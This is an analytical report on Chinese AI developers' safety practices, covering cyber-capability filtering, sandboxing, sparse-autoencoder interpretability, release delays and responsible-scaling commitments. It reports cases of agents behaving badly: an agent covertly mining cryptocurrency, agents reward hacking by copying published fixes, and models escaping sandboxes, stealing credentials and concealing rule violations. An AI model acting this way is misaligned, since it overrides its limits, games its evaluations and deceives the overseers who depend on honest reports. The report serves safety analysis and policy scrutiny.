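Moonshot comes closest to presenting a cyber score as a safety finding. It announced that removing hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro had lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking even though Moonshot had deliberately given up some of the gain.

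DeepSeek, by contrast, has given safety less space in its recent work. In 2025, the company published a long safety report on R1. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) has chapters on architecture, infrastructure, pre-training and post-training, but no heading devoted to safety. The headings in its main evaluation section cover performance at different levels of reasoning effort, in different agent programs and in teams of agents. DeepSeek writes that the model matches closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks. If that is right, the model's dangerous capabilities deserve more attention than R1's did.

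Alibaba has published more about misaligned behaviour than about dangerous capabilities. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent called ROME, describes how the company's cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the research team's servers during training. The team found that the agent, without being asked, had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency. The team then added training examples meant to make the agent behave more safely.

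This disclosure is unusually candid, and it concerns the kind of behaviour that misalignment evaluations are supposed to catch. But Alibaba found the problem by accident, through an ordinary security system. In a misalignment evaluation, testers would have deliberately given the agent an opportunity to misuse its access and recorded how often it did so.

### Cheating during training

ROME's behaviour was extreme. A more common problem is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. If reinforcement learning scores a bug-fixing agent only on whether the software passes its tests, the agent may get the same reward for getting around the tests as for fixing the bug. Rewarding the workaround makes the agent more likely to cheat next time.

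Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to repair faulty software by working from a bug report. Some instead looked for the fix that the software's developers had already published, and copied it. The paper gives cases from five projects and pairs what each agent wrote about its plans with what it did next.

Xiaomi first addressed this with training examples based on real cases of cheating. In each example, the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, rewrites the step where it went wrong and then follows the instructions. Xiaomi reports that these examples improved the model's alignment. The company also carefully prepares the training environments, attacks them to find loopholes and audits the agents' behaviour throughout training.

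DeepSeek's agents also learned to exploit loopholes during training, according to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026). The company's defences are part of DSec, the system it uses to run agents in sealed-off computing environments called sandboxes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that agents can't be trusted and might damage files, use up resources or interfere with other tasks.

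DSec therefore limits what each agent can reach. A researcher can let a sandbox download packages from one website and block another, which helps keep the agent from fetching a ready-made answer. The sandboxes are connected to the servers that train the model only by a single controlled route. Agents can create projects and pass on permissions, but only permissions they already have. One unit of DeepSeek's system runs about three million sandboxes a day.

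Z.ai takes similar precautions when it benchmarks GLM-5.3. It limits which websites the model can visit, removes the software's version history, where a fix might be recorded, and in one test uses another language model to look for forbidden downloads. The company obviously expects some cheating, but the card treats it as a threat to the accuracy of the scores and doesn't report how often GLM-5.3 tried to cheat.

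Measures against reward hacking are probably spreading quickly because they save developers money. An agent that copies its answers learns little about programming, so a company that ignores cheating wastes expensive computing time. Tests for deception have no such immediate commercial benefit, because a model that behaves badly only when it finds no sign of monitoring could still do well in training and sell well afterwards.

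### The risks companies don't report on

Among the Shanghai lab's seven risk areas, cyberattacks are the main one on which Chinese companies publish quantitative results. For uncontrolled AI research, Z.ai reports a capability score but no risk assessment. The accounts of reward hacking are somewhat relevant to deception, but none of these companies appears to have published results on whether its models lie under pressure or hide their abilities from testers.

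Chinese companies also seem to have published no results on biological or chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion, self-replication or collusion between agents. Some may have run tests without publishing them, as Z.ai claimed in its 2025 survey answers. The gap on biological weapons is the most serious, because the Shanghai lab couldn't conclude that most models were safe in that area.

Loss of control may stay neglected for longer. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework for open-weight models because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse. That is a defensible reason to treat open and closed models alike, but not to skip the tests, because a model that resists human control would be dangerous in either form.

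## Do Chinese developers use interpretability tools?

At least one developer, Alibaba, does. It has published a large set of interpretability tools for its Qwen models, but has mainly shown how they can fix faults and improve training. Chinese universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also publish regularly in the field. No Chinese developer seems to have reported using interpretability tools as part of a safety assessment before releasing a model.

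That gap matters most for detecting deception and hidden goals, because a model's internal activity might reveal them when behavioural tests do not.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most widely copied tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) counts among the field's central techniques. SAEs are useful because a single number inside a model rarely stands for a single concept. The model has more concepts to represent than it has numbers, so it seems to store each concept as a direction, or a particular combination of many numbers. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few such directions, called features.

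He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, set out the standard version. Let x be the list of numbers at one point in the model. An encoder turns x into a list of feature strengths, f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are tables of learned numbers, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of these to make the following sum as small as possible:

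‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared difference measures how badly the SAE reconstructs x. The rest is a charge for using features, and λ sets the price.

Suppose x is (3.1, 3.9), λ is 0.1, and the SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could reconstruct x exactly with 3.1 of feature 1 and 3.9 of feature 2, for a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.70. It could also use 5 of feature 3 alone, which gives (3, 4). The error is then 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and the penalty is 0.50, for a total loss of 0.52. Training favours the second option because its total loss is lower, even though the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate.

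Real SAEs are much bigger. Those in Llama Scope rewrite 4,096 numbers using about 50 active features out of 32,000 or 128,000. To label a feature, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 20 passages that activated the feature most strongly and asked for a description. In a sample they checked by hand, about 10% of features had no discernible meaning.

Researchers check such labels by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes. If a feature is labeled "Chinese text", for example, strengthening it should make the model switch to Chinese.

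### From Fudan to Alibaba

In October 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai released Llama Scope, an early Chinese contribution to interpretability. The team trained 256 sparse autoencoders on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with two sizes at each of four positions in each of the model's 32 layers.

The design came from the United States. Anthropic popularised SAEs for language models in 2023, and in June 2024 OpenAI published a variant called Top-K, which replaces the penalty for using features with a fixed limit on how many can be active. Four months later, the Fudan team modified this variant and applied it to a whole model. In their tests, the modified version cut the number of active features from about 150 to 50 without making the reconstruction worse. Larger SAEs also found more specific concepts. One had a feature for Brexit, while the smaller version had only a general feature for historical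 movements.

Alibaba followed in spring 2026 with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of Top-K SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* cites both Llama Scope and the American work.

| Organisation | Models studied | Layers covered | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet | One | 1 million to 34 million |
| OpenAI (2024) | GPT-4 | One | 128,000 to 16 million |
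| Google (2024) | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | All | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Fudan University (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Alibaba (2026) | Seven Qwen models, 1.7B to 35B | All | 32,000 to 128,000 |

Alibaba studied fairly small models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI studied large commercial ones. Six of Alibaba's seven are also base models rather than finished chatbots. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly fills this gap with SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3. The focus on base models may not be a severe limitation, because the Fudan team found that nearly all the SAEs it tested worked about as well on the chat version of Llama as on the base version.

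### What Alibaba does with its features

Most of the applications in *Qwen-Scope* concern product quality. For example, Qwen models sometimes slip into Chinese while answering in another language. Alibaba's researchers found that the Chinese-language feature grows stronger over the last few words before the switch. They then added a training penalty that applied whenever this feature was too active in non-Chinese text. In one comparison, the share of answers that slipped into Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It fell less for an eight-billion-parameter model, from 0.96% to 0.66%.

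The team handled endless repetition differently. The feature behind it was also active when a model had good reason to repeat something, such as a user's question, so suppressing the feature might have damaged this useful behaviour. Instead, the researchers strengthened the feature during reinforcement learning to produce examples of endless repetition that the model could learn to avoid. Endless repetition fell much faster than in ordinary training.

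Two applications are closer to safety. The first is a detector for toxic text that checks whether any of a few chosen features is active. It reached an F1 score above 90 out of 100 in English without further training. Features chosen from English examples also worked well in Russian and French but noticeably less well in Chinese, so a Chinese company would probably need to choose features from Chinese examples.

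The other application produces safety training data. The researchers looked for safety-related features that their existing examples never activated. They had GPT-4 write requests to match those features, some disguised as jailbreaks, and kept only the requests that activated the intended feature. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the answers.

Alibaba then trained Qwen3-8B on 4,000 of these examples and 4,000 ordinary ones. Its safety accuracy, which counts both harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered, was 77.75%. Training on 8,000 ordinary examples gave 71.75%, and even 120,000 gave only 78.75%. The whole improvement over the 8,000 ordinary examples came from harmless requests, which the model refused 20.5% of the time instead of 34.5%. The model was no harder to misuse, as attacks succeeded slightly more often, 24% of the time against 22%.

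*Qwen-Scope* mentions monitoring for deception, hidden objectives and susceptibility to jailbreaks only as a direction for future work. Alibaba Cloud likewise promotes the tools for controlling outputs, sorting and producing data, training and evaluation. Alibaba has used interpretability and disclosed the results, but it hasn't shown that it used interpretability on any of its commercial models.

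*DLM-Scope*, which shares three contributors with *Qwen-Scope*, extends SAEs to diffusion language models, a newer kind of model that doesn't have to write text strictly from left to right. DeepSeek and ByteDance don't seem to have published anything comparable, and it is unclear whether Z.ai and Moonshot do this kind of research.

### Safety diagnosis in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has linked interpretability to safety more directly. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2026) combines a toolkit that runs more than 20 safety benchmarks with another, DeepScan, that examines a model's internals. The aim is to explain why a model fails a test as well as record the failure.

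DeepScan's built-in methods don't rely on SAEs. One of them gives a model safe, harmful and borderline requests, averages the internal activity for each group and measures how far apart the averages are. A model that represents safe and harmful requests in almost the same way should have trouble refusing only the harmful ones. The averages for Mistral-Small-24B were only 1.89 apart, and it did badly on a safety benchmark called Flames.

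But Google's Gemma-3-27B had a distance of about 2,999 and also did poorly on some tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that too much separation is also harmful, because the model can no longer judge borderline cases. This is plausible but far from established, because the comparison covers few models and raw distance also depends on how large a model's internal numbers are, which varies between model families.

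Another problem is that a model can do well on these internal measurements and still behave less safely, so they can't yet replace tests of behaviour. DeepScan found that the neurons for fairness and privacy overlapped less in Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air than in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which the lab considers a good sign. But GLM-4.5-Air had a lower overall safety score than either.

The lab ran DeepScan on models that were already public. The code is open, so a Chinese company could run it on an unreleased model, but there is no public sign that one has.

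### Interpretability before release

For comparison, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes an alignment assessment that relies partly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anthropic trained an SAE on a late development version of the model, according to the online summary *White-Box Interpretability*. The SAE's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass".

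Some earlier versions of the model had escaped from their sandboxes, stolen credentials and covered up rule violations. *Overview*, a companion summary, reports that features for concealment and manipulation were active during this behaviour. This evidence is valuable because accidental violations need a different remedy from deliberate, concealed ones. Anthropic also used interpretability in its June 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5.

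No Chinese developer seems to have done what Anthropic did. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 measures only what the model writes, and the newer documents on GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash have no safety sections. Alibaba has the tools and staff to do the same work as Anthropic, but says it had left that work for later.

Chinese companies may do more than they publish. Chow reports in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* that DeepSeek has tested its models internally for frontier risks without announcing the results. Those tests could have included interpretability, although nothing in the article suggests they did.

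Anthropic used and disclosed interpretability work on Mythos Preview, but there is no evidence that this work was binding on the release. Anthropic restricted access because of the model's hacking ability, not because of anything the SAE revealed. Chinese developers are one level behind Anthropic in this respect, rather than two.

### Foreign research on Chinese models

Researchers abroad have examined Chinese models whose developers haven't publicly analysed them in this way. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from the American interpretability company Goodfire, presents the first SAEs for DeepSeek-R1. This model has 671 billion parameters, about 19 times as many as the largest model in *Qwen-Scope*. Goodfire published the SAEs for anyone to use.

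Unlike with ordinary language models, steering R1 had no useful effect if it started with the first word of the response. It worked only after R1 had written its usual opening, a phrase like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about", according to *Paper of the Day*, a set of notes on the work. A safety monitor built for an ordinary model might therefore need changes before it worked on R1. DeepSeek would want to know this, and can now learn it for free.

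Alibaba's release has also attracted outside scrutiny. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* (2026) lets people browse individual features on a public website. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how accurately six of Alibaba's SAEs reconstruct a Qwen model's activity, alongside SAEs from Google, OpenAI and Fudan. It notes that Alibaba filtered out unusually large activations without specifying the threshold, which makes the company's work harder to reproduce.

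Outsiders can't do the same with Claude or GPT models because their weights are secret. In this one respect, the leading Chinese models are more open to independent safety research than their American competitors.

### Why the tools spread but stay in research

Interpretability has few barriers to entry because the papers are public, the code is free and researchers can practise on small models. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes training sparse autoencoders on two small Qwen3 models with an open library, mostly using its default settings.

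Chinese researchers also follow foreign safety work closely. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Chinese safety papers in Concordia AI's database rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. These papers cover all kinds of safety research, including interpretability. Concordia AI's newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) lists one from the Shanghai lab on the "mechanistic origin of moral indifference" and another from Peking University and others on hidden safety mechanisms.

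Chinese companies also face little outside pressure to use these tools for safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority, and that regulators focus on information security and political content. A developer can meet the regulators' demands with a filter or a guard model, without knowing why its model behaves as it does.

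SAEs also take a lot of work to maintain. They are specific to one model, so a developer that replaces its flagship every few months may have to train and label new ones each time, and a safety team would need them before launch. That work is hard to justify for a monitor that may never find anything, but easier if the same SAEs also stop a chatbot from slipping into Chinese. If interpretability reaches Chinese safety assessments, it will therefore most likely be through commercial uses like Alibaba's, because a company that already has SAEs for its flagship could use them to check for signs of deception with little extra work.

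## Have Chinese developers adopted responsible scaling?

Chinese developers have adopted responsible scaling only in part. None seems to have published a policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards or a halt, which is the core of responsible scaling. But in the second half of 2026, two companies changed a release because of what their models could do. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for up to two weeks, and Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai staff then helped write a framework for releasing open-weight models. The framework covers most of what a company policy would, but doesn't commit Z.ai to following it.

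### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) says that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies, and that their absence didn't necessarily mean they weren't interested.

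Companies that signed the Seoul text agreed to decide in advance what level of severe risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed to explain how they would keep their models below that level and what they would do if a model reached it. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard was good enough. They were to publish these plans before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

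In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments, a domestic counterpart to the Seoul commitments, which sixteen of them had not signed. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer sees good reason to believe that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The two overlap on testing and openness but differ on what should happen after a bad test result.

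| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming for severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about capabilities and limitations | Yes | Yes |
| Staff and structures responsible for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Research on the risks of large models | Yes | Yes |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Mainly protection of unreleased weights | More comprehensive |
| Safety measures for open-source releases | No specific clause | Yes |
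| A level of risk the company considers intolerable | Yes | No |
| Steps to take if a model reaches that level | Yes | No |
| No release if safeguards are inadequate | Yes | No |
| A published safety framework | Yes | No |

The Chinese text contains nothing that connects test results to decisions. If a company's red team finds that a new model can break into a typical office network, a company that signed in Seoul should already have written down whether that is intolerable and what happens next. One that signed only the Chinese text has kept its promise by testing, and can release the model immediately.

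Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. But the clause on open-source releases suits companies that publish their weights, and the Seoul text has nothing as specific.

The Chinese commitments may also carry more weight in China than a foreign pledge would. A think tank under the industry ministry announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. The alliance's recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 became a foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The new commitments could also become law, but such a law would require tests and safety teams, not a halt.

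Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text at the Paris summit. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association there, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Z.ai did not publish a safety framework by the deadline.

### The grades of July 2026

Z.ai still had not published a framework sixteen months later, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its 2026 index on 3 June. Neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek. For the index, a panel of seven experts graded each company on six subjects. One of these is safety frameworks, which covers how a company identifies, analyses and deals with risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

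| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

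The Chinese companies are well behind the three American leaders, but nationality explains only part of the ranking. Mistral, a French company subject to the European Union's AI law, came last, and the American company xAI finished below Z.ai and Alibaba.

Z.ai and Alibaba scored above an F for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The panel attributes this mostly to Chinese regulation, not the companies' own choices. It calls leaving safety strategy entirely to the government "complete passivity". A company could defend this by arguing that the government should set the limits, but only if the official frameworks contain limits that stop a release.

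xAI did publish a framework and still got only a D. The panel found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment, so the thresholds had no practical force. A Chinese company that published a similar document tomorrow would have a better paper record, but its releases would be no safer.

Each grade is an average of experts' personal judgments, and each expert chose how to weigh the evidence, so the difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 is not meaningful. The cut-off date is a bigger limitation, because Z.ai and Moonshot took their most interesting steps after it.

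### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It said it would use the time to test the model further and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai then made the model available to more users and through its API, the paid connection that lets other companies' software use a model, and released the weights last.

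Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing a model's weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai's decision to do so is also notable because its founder, Tang Jie, had argued a month earlier that security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, 2026).

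A two-week delay can do some good even though anyone can download the model afterwards, because defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers get it. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in Linux and in widely used VMware and Apache software. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Still, two weeks is a short time to confirm that many flaws, fix them and distribute the repairs.

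Z.ai seems to have made a one-off decision rather than applied a rule. It announced the length of the delay before it had finished the tests, and there is no sign that it said what result would postpone the release further. A company whose release depends on test results should say this when it gives a target date. An analysis by the Italian company Noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, found that the weights appeared on 25 August, three days early. Other accounts say they appeared on 28 August, as planned, so the tests did not prolong the delay in either case.

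Z.ai also created much of the problem itself. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, although the company calls the hacking ability emergent. Both accounts can be true, since a company can train a skill on purpose and still be surprised by how strong it becomes. Under a responsible scaling policy, Z.ai would have decided how much hacking ability was acceptable before training began and measured it during training.

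Z.ai announced no safety delay for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. It released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, after offering the model anonymously on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha. Flash has 321 billion parameters, against 753 billion for the full model, so it is probably less capable at hacking. The *GLM-5.3* model card gives no cyber scores for Flash, so outsiders can't check whether Z.ai had good reason to treat the two models differently. By 2 September, users had downloaded Flash almost five times as often as the full model.

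The licence for the full GLM-5.3 model contains one unusual safeguard. A company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. As a safety measure, it targets the wrong companies, because large cloud providers already have security teams and something to lose. A small host with lax controls needs no review, and a criminal who runs the model privately can ignore the licence. The clause makes more sense as a way to gain leverage over large competitors.

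### Moonshot filters Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and from the simulated environments in which the model practised by trial and error, but kept general coding material. It measured the effect by comparing the model with a similar version trained without these cuts. In the test, which Moonshot has not published, a model must find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment.

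| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The released model fails 19% of the tasks, twice as many as the version without the cuts.

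DeepSeek's score in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) helps explain why Moonshot used filtering to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Moonshot has said that it aims not to publish weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability. Of the three models in its comparison, DeepSeek's was already the open-weight model best at hacking. Without the filtering, K3.1 Pro would have scored almost five points above DeepSeek's model instead of almost five points below it. If Moonshot meant the frontier among open models, the filtering kept it from breaking its own rule.

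However, Moonshot may have meant the frontier among all models. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models, and the version without the cuts might have been behind them too. In that case, Moonshot made cuts that the rule did not require. The company's short statement fits both readings, and a written policy would have made clear which one Moonshot meant.

This kind of limit also rises as competitors release more capable models. If DeepSeek publishes a model that solves 95% of the tasks, Moonshot can publish one that solves 94% and still say it has not moved the frontier. Each company behaves reasonably given what is already available, yet the most dangerous freely available model keeps getting more capable. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, would not rise this way.

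Moonshot may have had other motives, because the Chinese government had proposed export controls a week earlier. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that find vulnerabilities. Published weights are immediately available abroad, so Moonshot had reason to worry about releasing a model that excelled at both tasks. Kimi K3 had also attracted unwelcome attention in August by escaping from a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. But Moonshot must have planned the filtering well before the draft appeared, because a company can't remove data from a model's training in a week. The draft may have influenced how Moonshot presented the filtering, but is unlikely to have caused it.

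### The framework for open-weight models

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai published the most detailed Chinese guidance so far on when to release a model's weights. For models in the yellow zone, where risks are tolerable only with extra safeguards, the general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory relies on checking users' identities, restricting what they can ask and overseeing where the model runs. A developer can do none of these once the weights are public, so Tse and colleagues go through the framework stage by stage and replace the parts that no longer work.

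Their framework applies only to models near the frontier in a dangerous area, such as hacking. They argue that rules for every open model would burden researchers and small companies without making anyone much safer. Their discussion opens with the benefits of openness, including independent scrutiny, cheaper research and better tools for defenders.

#### Thresholds

The framework takes its red and yellow lines from the general framework, then adjusts them by considering four factors together. The first three are deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability, which the Shanghai lab also uses. The fourth is how well society can withstand the harm, for example through rapid software repairs or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A model crosses a threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can withstand.

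Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user who might misuse a model. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it, and well-resourced actors have skills and computing power comparable to the model developer's. If a professional team strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result, an ordinary user only has to download it, so the model's developer can't assume that difficult modifications will be rare.

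The framework sensibly takes society's defences into account, but the same model could then be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another. This is a problem because published weights reach every country at once, and a hospital in a poor country may take years to install fixes that a bank installs overnight. Tse and colleagues don't say whether the best-prepared or the worst-prepared society should set the limit.

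The framework also gives no numbers. It calls for an overall judgment rather than a separate test for each factor. Numbers would become outdated quickly, since the best hacking score on a benchmark can double between two versions of the same model. Without them, though, two careful teams could put the same model in different zones, and an outsider would have trouble proving either wrong. American policies have a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute's panel asked Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

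#### Tests and safeguards

Before releasing a model, a developer should attack it in the ways an outsider could, such as fine-tuning it on harmful examples, editing its weights or suppressing its internal patterns. Auditors should also have full access to the weights. Ordinary testing, in which someone types questions and reads the answers, gives only a lower limit on how dangerous the model could become.

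The developer should then compare the model with what is already available, because a model that adds nothing new adds little risk. A model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light checks. For GLM-5.3, the choice of tier depends on the benchmark. It scored slightly above the best American models at finding flaws but far below them at exploiting flaws, so Z.ai could justify either the strictest treatment or a milder one.

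Tse and colleagues recognise that this comparison has the same weakness as Moonshot's aim, because small increases in risk can add up over many releases even if each looks acceptable on its own. They recommend that developers review the trend periodically, but don't suggest how often or what should follow.

They openly acknowledge that few safeguards work. Guard models help against accidents and unsophisticated users, but anyone with the weights can switch them off. Methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge often only hide it, and researchers have undone some of them by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Encryption that would let a model run only with permission remains untested at this scale.

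They regard removing dangerous material before training as one of the most durable defences available, which favours Moonshot's approach over Z.ai's delay. However, a user can supply the missing information with the request, and researchers can't yet reliably tell which data produce which skills. Moonshot faces a further difficulty because Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

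#### Release decisions

The framework sorts models into the same three zones as the Shanghai lab's thresholds, but changes what a developer should do in each.

| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even for versions whose safeguards someone has removed | Publish the weights, with documentation and later monitoring |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and the platforms that host the model | Limit access to vetted users, release in stages, or offer the model only through an API for now |
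| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release until a new assessment |

The condition for the green zone is strict. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove most safety training, so a model with strong hacking skills would be unlikely to qualify, even if it consistently refuses harmful requests at release.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of choosing a suitable release channel. Its staged access fits the framework's yellow zone, but Z.ai then published the weights without restriction for almost everyone. The framework doesn't explain what has to change before a model can move from yellow to green, though by its standards better refusal training would not be enough. The most plausible change is that defenders had repaired some flaws in the meantime, which would count as greater resilience. In that case, Z.ai should have based the release date on the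 progress of the repairs, and there is no public sign that it did.

### Does the framework bind Z.ai?

The document gives recommendations to developers in general, and no clause commits Z.ai to following them. It doesn't name anyone at the company who decides which zone a model belongs in or who can block a launch. It also expects developers to reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on how much risk they are prepared to accept. A company policy exists largely to set that level of risk in advance.

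Three of the eight contributors work at Z.ai, so the company knows what good practice looks like. Its record on GLM-5.3, which it released three months before the framework, is mixed by that standard.

| Recommendation | What is public about GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Remove dangerous material from the training data | Z.ai trained the model on hacking tasks |
| Fine-tune the model to find its worst-case abilities | No results |
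| Compare it with existing models | Detailed scores on three hacking benchmarks |
| Let outsiders examine it before release | Selected security partners tested it, but their findings are not public |
| Release it in stages | Done, over 11 to 14 days |
| Publish safety evaluations with the weights | Capability scores only |

Z.ai could not have followed a framework that did not yet exist, but most of its recommendations were already in the research literature. The next flagship model will be a better test. If Z.ai reports a worst-case result and explains which zone it chose, the framework will have started to work as a policy, even without a formal promise.

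The document doesn't fulfil the promise Zhipu made in Seoul either, which required each company to publish its own thresholds and its plan for when a model reaches them. Z.ai could do this in a few pages by adopting the framework, naming the person who decides and describing at least one result that would stop a release.

### An outside assessment and a new department

Two other developers took steps in the autumn that a responsible scaling policy would normally include. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess one of its flagship models, and Concordia AI published the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) on 26 November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the fee in advance so that it would not depend on the outcome.

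These are good terms, and they go well beyond DeepSeek's 2025 safety report on R1, which mentions no outside red team. But Z.ai had already listed this version of V4 Pro among GLM-5.3's competitors in August, and DeepSeek had brought out V4.1-Flash in September, so the assessment came too late to affect the release. It could still influence the next model if DeepSeek acts on it.

ByteDance has begun by setting up a safety department. Its AI research unit, Seed, created Model-Alignment & Preparedness in October. Caijing's *字节跳动 Seed 单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026) describes an internal email that puts Yan Lin in charge, reporting to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. The old Responsible AI team and part of the chat team will move into the department. It is to write rules for how models should behave, build safety tests and protective systems, train models to be safer, monitor risks and work openly with outside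 evaluators. It will also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, on which Chinese companies have published almost nothing.

ByteDance's Seed is the first frontier laboratory in China to create a department for advanced AI risks, according to a report in The Paper cited in Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*. Seed is also looking for ten researchers worldwide (AsiaOne, *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive*, 2026). ByteDance reportedly formed a separate, company-wide department for AI data and safety in August (TechNode, *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department*, 2026).

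A department can run the tests that a responsible scaling policy needs, but ByteDance has not announced that its department can delay a launch. There is some reason to doubt that it can, because the department reports to Wu, who runs the unit that builds the models. Someone responsible for releasing the models would therefore settle any dispute between safety staff and developers.

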